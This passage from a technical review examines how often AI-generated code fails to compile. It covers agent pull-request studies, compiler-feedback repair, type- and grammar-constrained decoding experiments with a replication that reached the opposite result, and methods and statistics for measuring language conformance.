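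*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that about 75% of 99,930 automated runs on pull requests from five agents succeeded. OpenAI's Codex had the lowest success rate, at 64%, and Devin had one of the highest, at 81% to 83%. These rates don't measure code quality, because a run can fail due to a broken test, a formatting rule or a fault in the project's own setup. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), which studied a largely identical set of pull requests, found that maintainers merged 83% of Codex's proposals but only 54% of Devin's.

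Studies of rejected pull requests give more direct evidence about the cause, but most combine several kinds of failure. Ehsani and colleagues attributed 99 of 600 rejections to failed builds or tests, without separating the two. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports continuous integration failures in 6.9% of its sample. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 35.7% of 353 rejections showed a technical failure, a category that also includes reviewers' comments that the change didn't work.

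The most useful breakdown comes from Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, who read 326 bug fixes that maintainers had closed without merging and chose one main reason for each:

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Another pull request had solved the problem | 72 (22.1%) |
| Failed tests | 59 (18.1%) |
| Incorrect or incomplete fix | 50 (15.3%) |
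| Failed deployment | 10 (3.1%) |
| Failed build | 7 (2.1%) |

Maintainers had closed about a quarter of all the agents' bug fixes without merging them. If the sample is representative, a failed build was the main reason for rejecting roughly 0.6% of all the fixes. More may have failed to build at some point, since this figure excludes fixes that the agent later repaired and those that maintainers rejected mainly for another reason. The data also come from 2025 agents.

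Even these seven failures are not necessarily violations of a language specification. Alam and colleagues don't separate language errors from other faults, such as a missing library. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes an agent's change that broke the build under Go 1.24.1 because of incompatible tool versions. A reviewer fixed the build by updating a code-checking tool and changing the build settings, so the failure doesn't show whether the agent's Go code was valid.

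Data on embedded software, which runs inside devices, suggest that such causes may be common. *PhantomRun* (2026) found that 71.5% of compile errors in three open-source projects involved dependencies, mostly on hardware, and 15.6% were syntax errors. But these figures aren't specific to agents, and hardware causes fewer problems in ordinary software. To find out how often agents' code breaks language rules in real projects, researchers would have to read the compiler messages from the failed builds.

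### How well first-attempt rates predict the final result

If an agent compiles all its code, the final failure rate is roughly the first-attempt failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the agent can't repair. That share varies widely. In the Rust translation task, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.7 Code had similar first-attempt failure rates, 61% and 66%. With ordinary feedback, Gemini left 23% of its failures unrepaired and Kimi left 59%, so their final failure rates were 14% and 39%.

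A benchmark of first attempts can help someone choose a model, but it is a poor guide to how often that model's finished code will fail to compile. On both Rust tasks, the seven models ranked in much the same order before and after ordinary feedback, probably because a model that knows the language well also makes better repairs. If an agent skips the compiler, as some did in the experiments by Du and colleagues, the first-attempt rate is a more direct guide to how often its finished code will fail.

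Compiler feedback also can't correct errors that the agent's compiler doesn't report, so those errors are likely to stay in the finished code. Examples include signed overflow in C and a missing header that an older version of GCC happens to supply.

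## Experiments that block invalid tokens during generation

Constrained decoding blocks any token that would make it impossible to finish a valid program. This prevents some mistakes, whereas compiler feedback repairs them after the model has made them. Constrained decoding removes nearly all grammar errors, but capable models make few of those in common languages. Experiments that also block type errors have given conflicting results, mainly because the existing checker also rejects some valid programs.

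### How the algorithm works

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, describe constrained decoding as a loop:

1. The software draws a token from the model's probabilities, as in ordinary generation.
2. A checker determines whether the program so far, plus this token, could still become a valid program.
3. If it could, the software appends the token and returns to step 1. If not, the software sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and draws again.

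The software accepts the special token that ends the text only if the program is already complete and valid.

The checker tests whether a text *s* can be extended into a valid program. If *L* is the set of valid programs, these texts form the set of prefixes *L<sup>p</sup>* = {*s* : *s* followed by some *s′* is in *L*}. The empty text is in this set, and every accepted token keeps the text in it, so if the loop ends, the program is valid. An ordinary compiler can't do this check because it would reject almost every unfinished program.

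Mündler and colleagues give an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. Microsoft no longer maintains a written specification for TypeScript, so in practice the compiler sets the rules. Suppose a model has written this much of a function that tests whether a text contains a whole number:

```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
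```

The table shows what a grammar check and a type check would do with five continuations:

| Continuation | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Blocks | Blocks | The bracket after `parseInt` is still open |
| `ber` | Allows | Blocks | The program has not declared `number` |
| `()` | Allows | Blocks | `num` is a number, not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allows | Blocks | `parseInt` requires text, and `num` is a number |
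| `.toString()` | Allows | Allows | It converts the number to text |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. With the type check, it wrote `.toString()`.

### Why types are harder to check than grammar

A parser can apply a grammar using only the constructs that are open and the beginning of the current word. For example, a comma or a closing bracket may follow `parseInt(num`, whatever `num` stands for. The grammar is also the same for every program, so software can do most of the computation in advance. In *SynCode*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024) built a table of the tokens that can follow in each state of the parser's word recogniser. Building it took about 6 to 10 minutes for Python or Go, and the same model could then reuse it for every program in that language.

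Names and types differ from program to program, so a type checker can't prepare such a table. It must also look ahead. In the example, `num` has the wrong type for `parseInt`, but this isn't yet an error because `.toString()` could follow. The checker that Mündler and colleagues built searches for a series of operations that turns a number into a string. Such a series could continue forever, so the search ignores the more complicated types. The checker covers only part of TypeScript and has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with more than 427,000 in the official compiler.

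Checking tokens also slows generation. When the researchers checked every token in the vocabulary before each draw, generation exceeded a five-minute limit on every problem. Drawing a token first and then checking it is much faster, because the first token drawn is nearly always acceptable (99.4% of the time for Gemma 2 2B). Even so, the type check added 39% to 52% to the average model's generation time. Later work tries to reduce this kind of delay. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) describes a system that updates the constraints when new declarations appear, which is about 11 times faster than rebuilding them.

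### Sound and complete constraints

A checker is sound if every finished program that it allows is valid. It is complete if it allows every valid program. If *C* is the set of programs that the checker allows, soundness means *C* ⊆ *L* and completeness means *C* ⊇ *L*. (Ugare and colleagues use the two words the other way round.)

A grammar check for TypeScript can be complete, but it isn't sound, since it allows `parseInt(num, 10)`. The type checker is designed to be sound but isn't complete, as the `ber` row of the table shows. TypeScript lets a program call a function before defining it, so `parseInt(number())` would be valid if a later function called `number` returned a string. The checker doesn't support such forward references, so it blocks the token. Programmers would rarely write this particular program, but forward references are common.

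### Grammar constraints

Ugare and colleagues tested SynCode with three models from before 2024: CodeGen-350M, WizardCoder-1B and LLaMA-7B. The models wrote Python and Go solutions to short programming problems from two benchmarks. Without SynCode, about 6% of the Python programs and 25% of the Go programs had syntax errors. SynCode reduced the number of syntax errors by 96.07%. Across all models and both languages, the number of programs with syntax errors fell from 4,050 to 157.

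Every remaining error came from a program that reached the length limit before it was complete. The algorithm guarantees that the text can still become a valid program, but not that the model will finish it.

The constraints also did little to make programs work. On the HumanEval benchmark, LLaMA-7B without constraints made syntax errors in more than a fifth of its Go programs. SynCode removed 99% of these errors, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 3.8% to 4.25%. Most of the corrected programs evidently had other faults. The benefit was larger in SQL, where Llama 3.2 3B's share of correct database queries rose from 28.6% to 34.9%.

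### Type constraints and the 94% to 6% split

Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short problems. Across their experiments, about 94% of compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. They counted any compile error that wasn't a grammar error as a type error, including undeclared names and functions that may end without returning a value. They identified syntax errors with a separate parser because the official compiler doesn't clearly distinguish the two kinds.

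These percentages are shares of errors, not failure rates. When the models wrote HumanEval programs from a description, 292 of 3,816 programs (7.7%) failed to compile, and only 33 (0.9%) had syntax errors. The models had largely learned TypeScript's grammar and mostly broke rules that connect one part of a program to another. This matches the studies that classify errors in C++, Java and Rust. Grammar constraints can therefore prevent few errors in a common language. They should be more useful in COBOL or Gleam, where grammar errors are frequent, though neither these tests nor SynCode's cover such languages.

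Type constraints reduced compile errors by an average of 75.3% per model on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. A perfect grammar check would have removed 9.0% and 4.9%, respectively. One of the corrected programs shows the interference between languages described in earlier sections. While translating a Python program to TypeScript, Gemma 2 2B copied the call `s.split()`, which is valid in Python. TypeScript requires a separator argument, so the checker blocked the closing parenthesis and the model wrote `s.split(' ')`.

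The gain in working programs was again smaller. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5% of its original value across the models and both benchmarks. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

### A replication with the opposite result

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same checker with the same six models. They generated about 57,000 HumanEval programs, with ten runs per model at each of three temperatures, and ran two of the models on MBPP as well. These are the HumanEval results at temperature 0.1:

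| Model | Passed tests, no constraints | Passed tests, constraints | Compiled, no constraints | Compiled, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

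Unconstrained generation passed more tests than constrained generation in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. For Qwen2.5 32B, the constraints also lowered the share of programs that compiled, although they are meant to raise it.

### Why the studies disagree

The two studies can be compared most directly at temperature 1, which both used. This table gives the share of HumanEval programs that failed to compile:

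| Model | No constraints, Mündler | No constraints, Biagiola | Constraints, Mündler | Constraints, Biagiola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.2% | 16.7% | 6.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 4.1% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 13.5% | 14.5% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 5.8% |

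The studies got nearly identical results without constraints, so their disagreement must come from how they applied the constraints. Biagiola and colleagues applied them to every program. Mündler and colleagues first generated each program without constraints and kept it if it compiled. They generated a new program with constraints only if the first didn't compile, to imitate a checker that supports all of TypeScript.

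Under that procedure, constraints can't turn a program that compiles into one that doesn't. Qwen2.5 32B wrote 17 programs that failed, and constrained second attempts reduced that number to two. At the replication's failure rate of 5.8%, about one failure would have remained, so the two results are compatible. The first result shows that constraints help when retrying after a failure, while the replication shows that this checker does harm when it is always on.

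The first study also does not compare its results with an unconstrained second attempt, which would have repaired some programs by chance. A related test suggests that a strong model could repair many programs without constraints. When Qwen2.5 32B received all 292 failed HumanEval programs from the six models, along with the compiler's messages, it produced compiling versions of 256 without constraints and 279 with them.

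### What an incomplete checker does to a program

Biagiola and colleagues took 4,231 HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them (23%). Besides forward references, it doesn't support user-defined classes, most imports and several other features. One rejected program had this structure, shown here in a shorter form:

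```ts
function countPalindromes(n: number): number {
  let count = 0;
  for (let i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
    if (isPalindrome(i)) count++;
  }
  return count;
}
function isPalindrome(k: number): boolean { /* ... */ }
```

The program is valid, but the model writes the call to `isPalindrome` before defining the function. With constraints on, the checker blocked the rest of the name after the model had written `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests for "not a number". In the short version above, `isNaN(i)` is false for every `i`, so the function would compile but always return zero.

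The model gets into this position because the software never goes back to an earlier token. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *AdapTrack* how much this can distort the output. They asked a model to complete a call that calculates the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a Python library. The model gave a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in that version, 19% to the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to the unrelated `matrix_power`. With constraints, the probability of `matrix_power` rose to 58%.

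The checker allowed `matrix_` because some valid names begin that way. It then blocked `rank`, which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. The remaining 0.41% was scaled up to 100%, which multiplied the probability of `power` by more than 200. In general, if *P*(*s*) is the probability that the model writes program *s*, and *Z<sub>i</sub>* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *i*, constrained decoding writes *s* with probability *P*(*s*)/(*Z*<sub>1</sub>*Z*<sub>2</sub>…*Z<sub>n</sub>*). The divisor varies between valid programs, so constrained decoding changes their relative probabilities. It is smallest for programs that pass through a point where the checker blocked almost all of the probability, so their probabilities increase the most.

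AdapTrack backtracks and chooses again when the checker blocks tokens that hold much of the model's probability. With type constraints, this improved results by up to 7.84% on HumanEval and 6.42% on MBPP, compared with constrained decoding without backtracking.

### Programs that never finish

A model may also fail to recover after the checker blocks its choice. Mündler and colleagues describe a program in which CodeLlama 34B tried to use `.sort` on a number. The checker blocked this, so the model chose `.toString` and then added one text operation after another until it ran out of space.

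Both studies stopped generating each program after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens and kept the unfinished text. An unfinished function usually doesn't compile and can't pass its tests, so it counts as a failure even though the checker never allowed a rule violation. In the replication, this happened to 3.5% of Qwen2.5 32B's constrained HumanEval programs at temperature 0.1 and to almost none of its unconstrained ones. In the earlier study, only programs that had already failed were at risk of this.

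Biagiola and colleagues report that constrained decoding produced invalid programs in only 0.69% of cases, excluding programs that ran out of time or tokens. A failure rate should include those unfinished programs, because users can't use them. Leaving them out makes the constraints seem to work almost perfectly.

Unfinished programs explain only part of the result for Qwen2.5 32B, since 9.1% of its constrained programs didn't compile. Checker crashes probably explain much of the rest. Biagiola and colleagues report that crashes fell by about three percentage points after they trained the model further to write programs that the checker accepts. This training also raised the share of constrained programs that passed their tests from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the same model's 82.0% without constraints. The improvement supports the checker's incompleteness as a main cause of the harm, because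 the checker had not changed.

### Complete grammar constraints

To test a complete checker, Biagiola and colleagues turned to TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They gave three models 100 tasks, ten times each, and counted how often the output matched the reference document exactly:

| Model | No constraints | Complete grammar | No space before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
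| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar improved the 2B model's result by about 54% in relative terms and the 32B model's by 2.5%. It made no difference to the 80B model, which made almost no syntax errors without it. TOML is much simpler than a programming language, so these gains may not carry over to TypeScript or Rust.

The last column shows that even a slightly incomplete grammar can do damage. The researchers removed one option from the grammar, so that the checker allowed `port= 80` but blocked `port = 80`. The two lines mean the same thing, but the second is the usual style. With this change, the 80B model ran out of time or tokens on 97% of its documents. Blocking comments or dotted keys such as `server.port` had no such effect. The harm depends less on how many valid programs a checker excludes than on how often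 the model would have written them.

### What guaranteed validity leaves out

Constraints enforce only the rules that somebody has built into the checker. TOML forbids a document from setting the same key twice, but its grammar allows it:

```toml
port = 80
port = 443
```

With the complete grammar, Qwen2.5 32B's invalid documents fell only from 102 to 66 per 1,000, the same number that Biagiola and colleagues attribute to conflicting keys. A sound type checker for C would likewise allow `a[x] = 0` even if `x` is out of range at run time.

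Some run-time guarantees are possible if the designers restrict the language. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) built a checker for sLua, their own simplified and strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua, and used it to generate rules for a video game. In sLua, types come before the expressions they describe, so the checker has fewer possibilities to check and can still allow every valid program. With further limits on the language and carefully designed game functions, the scripts also run to completion without errors. Programmers who need ordinary Lua or C can't use this solution.

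None of these experiments include the strongest models, because constrained decoding requires the probabilities of the possible next tokens, which the providers of closed models generally don't release in full. The providers could run the checks themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic already offer something similar for JSON, a common data format. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues consider it impractical to rebuild the Rust compiler's rules, since the existing code for them exceeds 600,000 lines. Generative compilation reuses the existing compiler instead.

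## How to design and read a measurement of conformance

The two TypeScript studies found nearly the same failure rates without constraints but opposite effects from adding them, because they applied the same checker in different ways. Procedure matters just as much in simpler measurements, where the compiler version, the method of finding code in an answer and the way of counting errors can each change the result a great deal. Suppose, for example, that a researcher wants to know how often a model asked for C17 code breaks the language's rules.

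### State the rules first

The researcher should name one edition of the standard in the prompt. Otherwise, a model that writes a C23 binary constant hasn't broken any rule it was given.

Researchers also need to decide in advance how to count some borderline cases. One is the use of optional C17 features, such as variable-length arrays, which a conforming compiler may leave out. Another is calls to POSIX functions such as `popen`. A study that counted every such call as a violation would report a high but uninformative violation rate. "C17 plus POSIX" is a sensible set of rules, as long as the researcher states it.

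### Choose a checker for each layer

| Layer | Checker for C17 | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, names and types | Two compilers in strict C17 mode | Programs that either compiler rejects |
| Library interface | The same compilers, with no headers added automatically | Missing headers, in a separate column |
| Run-time rules | Sanitizers, on every test | Programs with a violation, and how many programs ran |
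| Coding standard, if the project has one | A MISRA checker | Violations, apart from all the others |

DSL-Bench kept its syntax and semantic checks separate. Doing the same makes sense here, because a single "valid code" rate would not show which check failed.

Sanitizers depend on good tests. When Nogueira and colleagues checked PROBE's tests on human-written Python solutions, the tests ran 97% of the lines and caught 89% of the small bugs that a tool had inserted. But a test can run the line `sum = a + b;` without making the sum overflow. PROBE doesn't require tests with extreme values, partly because some would need inputs too long for a model to write.

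### Fix the compiler and its options

For C, these commands are a reasonable start:

```
gcc -std=c17 -pedantic-errors -c program.c
clang -std=c17 -pedantic-errors -c program.c
```

The option `-pedantic-errors` works like `-pedantic` but turns the warnings into errors. To see how much these choices matter, take a file that calls `report(3);` without declaring `report`, which another file defines:

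| Compiler and options | Result |
|---|---|
| GCC 13, default options | Compiles with a warning |
| GCC 14, default options | Error |
| GCC 13, `-std=c17 -pedantic-errors` | Error |
| GCC 14, `-std=c90` | Compiles, because C90 allows the call |

The first two rows surprised a GCC user, who asked on a mailing list whether the change was intentional, since both versions default to the same edition of C. Arsenović (2024), in *gcc-14*, replied that the change was intentional and that GCC had previously accepted the invalid code as an extension. The two versions give the same result when strict options are used.

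Strict mode still has gaps. According to the GCC manual, the pedantic checks skip any expression that follows the keyword `__extension__`. A program can therefore contain `__extension__ (x ?: y)`, which is not standard C, and compile without a diagnostic. The manual reserves this keyword for system headers, so the researcher should search the generated code for it. An option that reports every departure from the standard would solve the problem, but according to the GCC manual (2018), there are no plans to add one.

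A second compiler helps because it may report an extension that the first one misses. If the two disagree about a program, someone has to check the program against the standard.

Compiling with `-Wall -Werror`, which turns on warnings and treats them as errors, tests something other than conformance. These options reject a program with an unused variable, which is valid C. They also reject programs that might have undefined behaviour at run time. Red Hat explains that the standard forbids a compiler from rejecting such a program unless the compiler can prove that every execution would be undefined.

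Library versions need the same care, as the missing `<cstdint>` showed. The easiest way to record all the versions is to run the compilers in a container (a packaged software environment) and publish the container with the results. PROBE uses containers partly for this reason.

### Test the checkers on known programs

Before testing a model, the researcher should run programs whose status is already known. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* used only RosettaCode tasks whose human-written C solution compiled unchanged. Nogueira and colleagues filtered PROBE's reference solutions by removing those that the original dataset marked as wrong, then those that failed the dataset's few tests, and finally those that failed a larger set they had put together.

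If a valid program fails, the setup is at fault. For example, running a correct Java program without a public class would have shown whether the 593 "missing public class" errors came from the benchmark or the language.

The researcher also needs invalid programs, because a checker that accepts everything would accept every reference solution. A dozen short files would do, each with one violation, such as a missing header, a misspelt variable or an out-of-range index.

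### Separate bad answers from bad programs

A model's answer often contains explanations as well as code, so the test software has to extract the code. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* kept only the first block of code. If a model put a function in one block and `main` in the next, the software would discard `main`, and GCC would report an error even though the model had written a correct program. Qwen 3 4B's 79-point gain suggests that extraction can have a large effect.

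Reporting two rates is useful. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 contain no C program, and the compiler rejects 48 of the other 960. The user got no valid program 8.8% of the time, but only 5.0% of the C programs broke the rules. The first rate matters to someone choosing a tool, and the second is better evidence of how well the model has learned C. Programs cut off by the model's length limit also need their own column.

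### Record first attempts and repairs separately

Repairs can hide most first-attempt failures, so the two need separate columns, as in the Rust results of Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues.

The best baseline for a repair experiment is the first attempt in the same run. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, the first prompt was identical in the runs with and without feedback, so any difference between the two first-attempt rates should be chance:

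| Model | Compiled, run without feedback | Compiled, first attempt in the run with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 62.7% | 68.5% |
| Code Llama 7B | 48.2% | 46.4% |

Most models differed by less than three percentage points, but Qwen 3 30B differed by almost six. Its gain from feedback is 33 points measured against the separate run and 27 points against its own first attempts.

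### Publish the raw outputs

Other researchers can repeat a measurement with a newer compiler only if they have the generated programs. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) released the pass-or-fail results of 15,840 runs on LeetCode problems but not the generated code. Readers can use these results to check the statistics, but not to find out which programs broke a rule of the language.

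Raw data also help readers resolve mistakes in a paper. One of PROBE's tables gives identical figures for run-time errors and for answers without code. For Qwen2.5 14B on the hardest problems, both are 16%, and the outcomes add up to 116%. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate of answers without code rounds to zero for every model, so somebody probably copied the wrong column. Nogueira and colleagues published their data, so anyone can recount the results.

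### Error share and failure rate

Even with careful measurements, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a percentage. These are the C++ results of two models in the larger study by Nogueira and colleagues, with the plain prompt:

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 8,255 | 8,255 |
| Errors recorded | 571 | 2,486 |
| Missing imports | 532 | 1,331 |
| Missing imports as a share of errors | 93.2% | 53.5% |
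| Programs with a missing import | 6.4% | 16.1% |

Qwen forgot imports two and a half times as often as Gemini, though you couldn't tell this from the shares alone. Missing imports make up a much larger share of Gemini's errors because it made only 39 other errors, compared with Qwen's 1,155.

The error share indicates that a tool that adds headers automatically would fix nearly all of Gemini's rejected programs but leave many of Qwen's unfixed. To compare how often two models make a mistake, though, the reader needs the number of programs with that mistake divided by the number of programs each model wrote.

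### Several errors in one program

Error counts also exceed the number of failed programs. Across both prompts, Nogueira and colleagues recorded 12,615 errors in 9,953 rejected C++ programs. Dividing the errors by all 115,570 programs would give 10.9%, but only 8.6% of the programs failed.

The gap can vary between conditions, which makes comparisons misleading. Step-by-step prompting lowered the number of C++ errors by only 12%, but PROBE's failure rates imply that it lowered the number of rejected programs by about a third, from roughly 5,900 to 4,000. The programs that still failed would then have had more errors each, on average. These program counts are approximate because PROBE's rates are rounded to whole percentages.

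A single mistake can also set off a cascade of compiler messages. Suppose `read_name` returns text and another file defines it, but this file doesn't declare it:

```c
int main(void) {
  char *name = read_name();
  return name == 0;
}
```

GCC 14 reports that the function has no declaration. It also reports a type mismatch, because it still follows an old C rule, described in a Fedora proposal, that an undeclared function returns an `int`. One missing line has therefore caused two errors in different categories. GCC's porting guide recommends fixing missing declarations before type conversions.

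Researchers handle cascades in different ways. Nogueira and colleagues allowed several labels per program, the Structured Text study used the compiler's first message, and *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* used the most common one. These methods can classify the same program differently. For example, if a program has one misspelled type name and uses an undeclared variable ten times, the first message may be about the type name, while the most common one may be about the variable. The choice of method doesn't affect the failure rate, because a rejected program counts once however many messages it produces.

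### Correcting a classifier's count

Large studies use a language model to label errors, and its mistakes affect the totals. Researchers can estimate the size of the effect from a sample that people have labelled by hand. Precision is the fraction of the classifier's labels that are right. Recall is the fraction of the true cases that it finds. Multiplying the observed count by precision removes the false labels, and dividing by recall adds the missed cases:

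corrected count = observed count × precision / recall

Nogueira and colleagues applied this correction and found that it changed none of their overall trends. They don't print the corrected totals, but their precision and recall figures are enough to calculate some:

| Category | Observed | Precision | Recall | True cases in the sample | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import, C++ | 3,795 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 44 | 3,915 |
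| Out-of-range access, C++ | 970 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 33 | 780 |
| "Other" compile error, Rust | 334 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 | 1,336 |

The count of missing imports barely changes. Out-of-range accesses fall by a fifth, because of the mislabelled segmentation faults.

In the last row, the correction quadruples the count of "other" errors in Rust because the classifier found only one of the four cases in the sample. If it had found two, the corrected count would be 668. With so few cases, the correction is little better than a guess, and nobody knows how many such errors there were.

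The correction also assumes that the classifier performs equally well on the sample and on the full data, which may not hold for an individual model. For example, gpt-oss-120b made almost no import errors in C++, so even a few false labels would make up most of its count, and the average precision of 0.98 would be far too high for that model.

### Why 8,255 programs count as about 2,750

The uncertainty in a measured failure rate has two sources, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises because a benchmark contains only some of the possible questions. Generating more programs per problem reduces only the prediction noise.

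For *n* independent programs and a failure rate *p*, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of the estimate. With 8,255 programs and a rate of 5%, this is 0.47 percentage points.

But each PROBE model wrote five programs for each of 1,651 problems, and programs for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of passing the tests, a model would solve 92% of problems within five attempts. In PROBE, models usually solved at most 12 percentage points more problems with five attempts than with one.

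The standard adjustment divides the number of programs by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of programs per problem and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of programs for the same problem, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). With five programs per problem and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 8,255 programs are then equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±0.47 to ±0.81 points.

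The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value may be higher. In their LeetCode study, Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. A correlation of 0.744 would widen the interval in the PROBE example to about 0.9 points. But that study measured whether programs passed their tests, not whether they compiled, and it used a temperature of 0.3. PROBE's higher temperature makes programs more varied, which may lower the correlation.

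The same formula can help a researcher decide how to spend a budget. For a 5% failure rate and a correlation of 0.5, it gives these intervals:

| Problems | Programs per problem | Total programs | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,651 | 1 | 1,651 | 1.05 points |
| 1,651 | 5 | 8,255 | 0.81 points |
| 1,651 | 50 | 82,550 | 0.75 points |
| 3,302 | 5 | 16,510 | 0.58 points |

Doubling the number of problems makes the uncertainty interval much narrower, whereas writing ten times as many programs per problem barely narrows it. Zhou and colleagues similarly estimated from their data that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model. They still recommend two or three runs, because researchers can't measure the correlation between runs from only one.

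All these intervals are for predicting how a model would do on new problems of the same kind. If the only question is how it does on these 1,651 problems, the choice of problems adds no uncertainty, and the interval shrinks to 0.33 points. The ordinary calculation gives 0.47 points, which is wrong for both questions. In the LeetCode study, it gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

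### Comparing two models

Ignoring this correlation can make a ranking look more certain than it is. Using intervals that accounted for it, Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell apart the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models. Nogueira and colleagues compared error shares with tests that assume independent observations, so some of the smaller differences they call significant may not be, though a gap as large as 93% against 54% would remain significant.

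Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models problem by problem when both have attempted the same set. Suppose one model fails 5% of the time and another 6%, with the PROBE design and the same correlation of 0.5 within problems. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a difference of 1.0 ± 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. But models tend to fail on the same problems. If the correlation between the two models' results is also 0.5, the paired calculation gives 1.0 ± 0.85 points, which excludes zero. The paired calculation requires no extra testing, but it does need results for each problem, which is another reason to publish them. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates both clustered and paired intervals from such data.

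Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, which some researchers do to remove noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make results vary more from one problem to the next. Miller makes an exception when people will use the model at that setting. A temperature of zero also does not guarantee identical answers from commercial models, as Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge.

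The usual formula also fails when errors are very rare. With generative compilation, Claude Opus 4.8 had no compile errors in what were probably 60 outputs, so the formula would give an interval of zero width. Yet a model with a true failure rate of 5% would produce 60 outputs without a compile error about one time in 20.

### Why rates from different languages are hard to compare

A failure rate depends on the language's rules as well as the model's knowledge of them. This line is valid in C but not in C++, which requires an explicit conversion:

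```c
char *buffer = malloc(100);
```

A model that writes that same line in both languages has a higher failure rate in C++. The near-zero rates for Python have a similar explanation. The test setup also adds differences, because automatic headers help in C++ but can't supply the number conversions that Rust requires.

Comparing models within one language is safer than comparing languages. To compare languages, a researcher could give human programmers the same problems and measure how much more often the model fails than they do in each language. The human programs would have to be first attempts, like the model's.

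### A checklist for reading a published figure

- Which edition of the language did the prompt ask for, and did the checker enforce it?
- Which compiler, version and options did the researchers use?
- Is the percentage a share of programs or a share of errors?
- Does it describe first attempts, or programs that the model had a chance to repair?
- Where did the researchers count answers with no code, code in the wrong language and unfinished programs?
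- How many different problems were there, and does the interval allow for several programs per problem?
- If a language model labelled the errors, how many cases of this kind did people check by hand?
- Do human-written programs pass the same check?
- Which models did the study test, and when did they come out?
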